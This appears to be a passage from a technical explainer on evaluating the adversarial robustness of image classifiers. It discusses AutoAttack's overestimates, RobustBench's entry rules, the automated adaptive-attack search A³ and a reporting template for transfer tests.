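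Leaving out Square Attack is reasonable because it had barely any effect on Lee and Kim's randomized purifier. But both remaining attacks follow the target's own gradient. If that gradient is misleading, both may fail, and the tool has no black-box result to compare them with. A separate transfer test is therefore more valuable here than for an ordinary classifier, provided that its source model suits the defense.

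*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) shows that AutoAttack can greatly overestimate robustness. The study put a small convolutional network in front of a classifier and trained it briefly with a low learning rate. Every part was differentiable and the design had no obvious cause of gradient masking, yet the models resisted AutoAttack's gradient attacks unusually well. Black-box attacks were partly effective against single models but failed against randomized ensembles of several models. One such ensemble on CIFAR-10 had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

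### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard and library of robust classifiers, and it has used AutoAttack as its standard evaluation since October 2020. Its maintainers accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- They always give the same output for the same input.
- They do not run an optimization loop while classifying.

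The maintainers explain that defenses outside these limits often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, except for some with proofs of robustness. Evaluating such defenses properly would take an attack designed for each one, which a standard benchmark can't provide.

These rules correspond closely to the shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. RobustBench therefore excludes most defenses likely to show a reversal instead of testing them for one. DiffPure's random noise breaks the second rule, and Defense-GAN's search breaks the third.

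The rules can't exclude masking that a network learns during training. A network like v3-adv would meet all three conditions, so the benchmark relies on AutoAttack to find the problem in such networks.

In the CIFAR-10 table that Croce and Hein kept before RobustBench replaced it, a 2020 defense by Jin and Rinard had the highest claimed accuracy of the 44 entries, 71.22%. AutoAttack reduced that to 1.35%, which put the defense in 42nd place. Nine entries fell more than 10 points below their published scores, and none of them finished in the top 29.

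#### Results from outside evaluators

RobustBench's maintainers also worry that designers may adapt new defenses to AutoAttack. A network could learn to resist AutoAttack's four attacks in particular, much as v3-adv learned to resist Step-LL. The maintainers therefore welcome outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack has raised a warning, and they want to list the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for each model.

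The entry requirements don't include transfer attacks. But if transferred images stayed within the budget and fooled a listed model more often than AutoAttack did, they would prove that the model's listed score was too high, regardless of how the evaluator made them. The maintainers could check such a result quickly by measuring the size of each change and running the model once per image.

A high position on the benchmark is good evidence that a deterministic, differentiable classifier resists several strong attacks. It is little evidence that a purifier or a randomized ensemble with a similar AutoAttack score does too, because the benchmark's rules exclude both.

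### Can adaptive evaluation be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defense, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses in their study. But they also found that every successful attack used known techniques, and that the original evaluations had failed because of how their designers chose and combined those techniques.

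If the parts of a good attack already exist, a program can try many combinations of them. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built such a program, Adaptive AutoAttack (A³), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*.

#### How the search works

The program has full access to the code that runs the defended model, but needs no knowledge of how its designers trained it. It searches in two stages:

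1. **Find an easier model to attack.** The program tries replacing the backward pass of each component with a smooth approximation, as in BPDA, and then tries removing each layer whose input and output have the same size. It tests every option with APGD and keeps the one that gives the best results on the real defense.
2. **Find a sequence of attacks.** The program chooses from eight attack algorithms, their settings and a range of loss functions. It tests 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats. When it has found the best attack, it removes the images that this attack breaks and searches for another one that works on the rest.

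Yao and colleagues normally used three attacks in a row, so the final score is a per-example worst case.

The first stage can produce a transfer attack. When the program removes a layer, it crafts examples on the altered copy and then checks whether they also fool the original. Carlini broke Sabre's third version in the same way. But the program can't train an independent source model, because Yao and colleagues assume it has no access to the training data or method. Its sources are always modified copies of the target, so it would not replace tests that use separately trained networks.

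The choice of approximation can make a large difference, and a person has to think of which ones to try. For thermometer encoding at ε = 4/255, 50 steps of APGD reduced accuracy to 18.5% when the backward pass treated the encoding as the identity function, and to 3.7% when it used a small two-layer network trained to imitate the encoding.

The two-stage order may also cause the program to miss a useful altered copy, because it tests every copy with the same cross-entropy attack. If the loss saturates, that attack can fail on a copy where another loss would have worked well.

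#### Results on 24 defenses

Yao and colleagues compared their program, A³, with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defenses. To make the comparison fairer, they added BPDA to AutoAttack for defenses with components that lack usable gradients. On ten defenses, A³ lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On the other fourteen, the two were about equally strong, and A³'s attacks were typically twice as fast.

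The gains were very uneven. For five leading models from RobustBench, all based on adversarial training, the scores differed by less than 0.1 points. The large gains came from detectors, randomized defenses and defenses that obfuscate gradients, most of which RobustBench would not accept.

Extra computing time explains some of the improvement. On the adversarially trained version of k-Winners-Take-All at ε = 4/255, A³ reduced accuracy from 64.91% to 63.56% with its usual time limit. It reached 17.70% only when Yao and colleagues allowed 30 seconds per image for each attack. After a search of about 26 hours, the resulting attack ran for 38 hours, while AutoAttack took less than three. An evaluator who stopped at the usual limit would have overstated robust accuracy by more than 45 percentage points.

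For three defenses, Yao and colleagues could compare the program's attacks with attacks that experts had designed by hand and that were not in its search space:

| Defense | AutoAttack | A³ | Designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and co-authors | 77.64% | 39.54% with three attacks, 26.87% with eight | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained, ε = 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
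| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

In the k-Winners-Take-All test, the researchers removed the query attack that experts had used, to see whether the program could find a substitute. It found one nearly as strong. On the detector by Stutz and co-authors, the longer sequence of attacks did better than the experts. But on the other two defenses, the expert attack found adversarial examples for images on which the program had failed.

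#### How much the two sides disagree

Tramèr and colleagues are right that a fixed set of attacks can't evaluate every defense, and the 77.64% that AutoAttack left on the first detector supports them. But A³'s results show that their general claim is too strong, because a program can do a good part of the adaptation, including choosing the loss, removing obstructive layers and tuning settings.

Yao and colleagues describe their search space as inherently incomplete and expect experts to keep designing new kinds of attack. In 2021, they thought fully automated methods could not invent truly new attacks. That judgement was about the search tools of the time and doesn't rule out better ones.

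The word "adaptive" sometimes means less than it does in their work. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* presents a different tool, also called A³. It learns which starting points work well against a given model, and it stops early on images that seem hard to attack so it can use the remaining steps on others. It won a 2021 competition with 1,681 teams, and on nearly 50 models it lowered robust accuracy further than existing methods did, with about a tenth of the iterations.

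This makes the tool efficient for comparing models with sound gradients. If a model masks its gradients on some images, though, those images may seem hard to attack. The tool would then abandon the images on which the white-box attack was most likely to be failing, and the evaluator could reasonably start a transfer test with them.

Attacks also need testing, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, 2025) presents a framework that runs them under consistent conditions and allows continuous updates. The framework could help an evaluator choose a good white-box attack for familiar models, but the attack that ranks first on those models may still fail on a new defense.

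A transfer test is therefore still useful after an automated search, but its purpose changes. If A³ has already tried the obvious repairs, a reversal is less likely to come from too few steps or a poor loss, and is stronger evidence of a problem that the search space does not cover.

### A reporting template for a transfer test

The template below is for one transfer test on one defense. Lines marked "Inference" go beyond the published guidance and follow from the arguments and failed evaluations already described.

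| Line | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | The norm, ε, the scale of the pixel values, and the attacker's goal and knowledge | Carlini and colleagues |
| 2. Scope | Whether the defense claims to resist all attackers or only those limited to transfer | Inference |
| 3. Target | The released weights and code, with all preprocessing included | Carlini and colleagues |
| 4. Sources | Every source model, including one as similar to the target as possible, the undefended baseline if there is one, and a strong adversarially trained model | Carlini and colleagues |
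| 5. Source check | The accuracy of each source under the attack crafted on it | Inference |
| 6. Transfer attack | The algorithm, loss, steps, step size and confidence | Carlini and colleagues |
| 7. Software | The attack library, its version, and any resizing or rounding of the images | Inference |
| 8. White-box attack | The same details, how the attack was adapted to the defense, and the result of doubling the steps | Carlini and colleagues |
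| 9. Equal terms | Confirmation that both attacks had the same images, budget and definition of success | Inference |
| 10. Scores | Clean accuracy and robust accuracy under each attack, and the per-example worst case | Carlini and colleagues |
| 11. Overlap | The number of images broken by both attacks, by only one of them, and by neither | Inference, from the image-by-image comparison of Carlini and colleagues |
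| 12. Uncertainty | The standard error of the gap, and the number of transfer attacks tried | Inference |
| 13. Randomness | For a randomized defense, the number of draws per gradient | Carlini and colleagues |
| 14. Scoring passes | For a randomized defense, the number of passes per image, which must be the same for both attacks | Inference |
| 15. Query attack | The result of at least one attack without gradients, and any warnings from AutoAttack | Carlini and colleagues; Croce and Hein |
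| 16. Sensitivity | The smallest error in a deliberately weakened white-box attack that the transfer attack could reveal | Inference, from the advice of Carlini and colleagues to test attacks on weak models |
| 17. Finding | The best upper bound on robust accuracy, and separate evidence for any claim about gradients | Inference |

For the hypothetical denoiser in front of an adversarially trained classifier, the finding could read: "Accuracy was 61% under PGD through the full defense, 47% under the strongest transfer attack, and 44% under all attacks together, so PGD overstated robust accuracy by at least 17 points. We don't yet know whether the denoiser masks its gradients or our PGD settings were poor."
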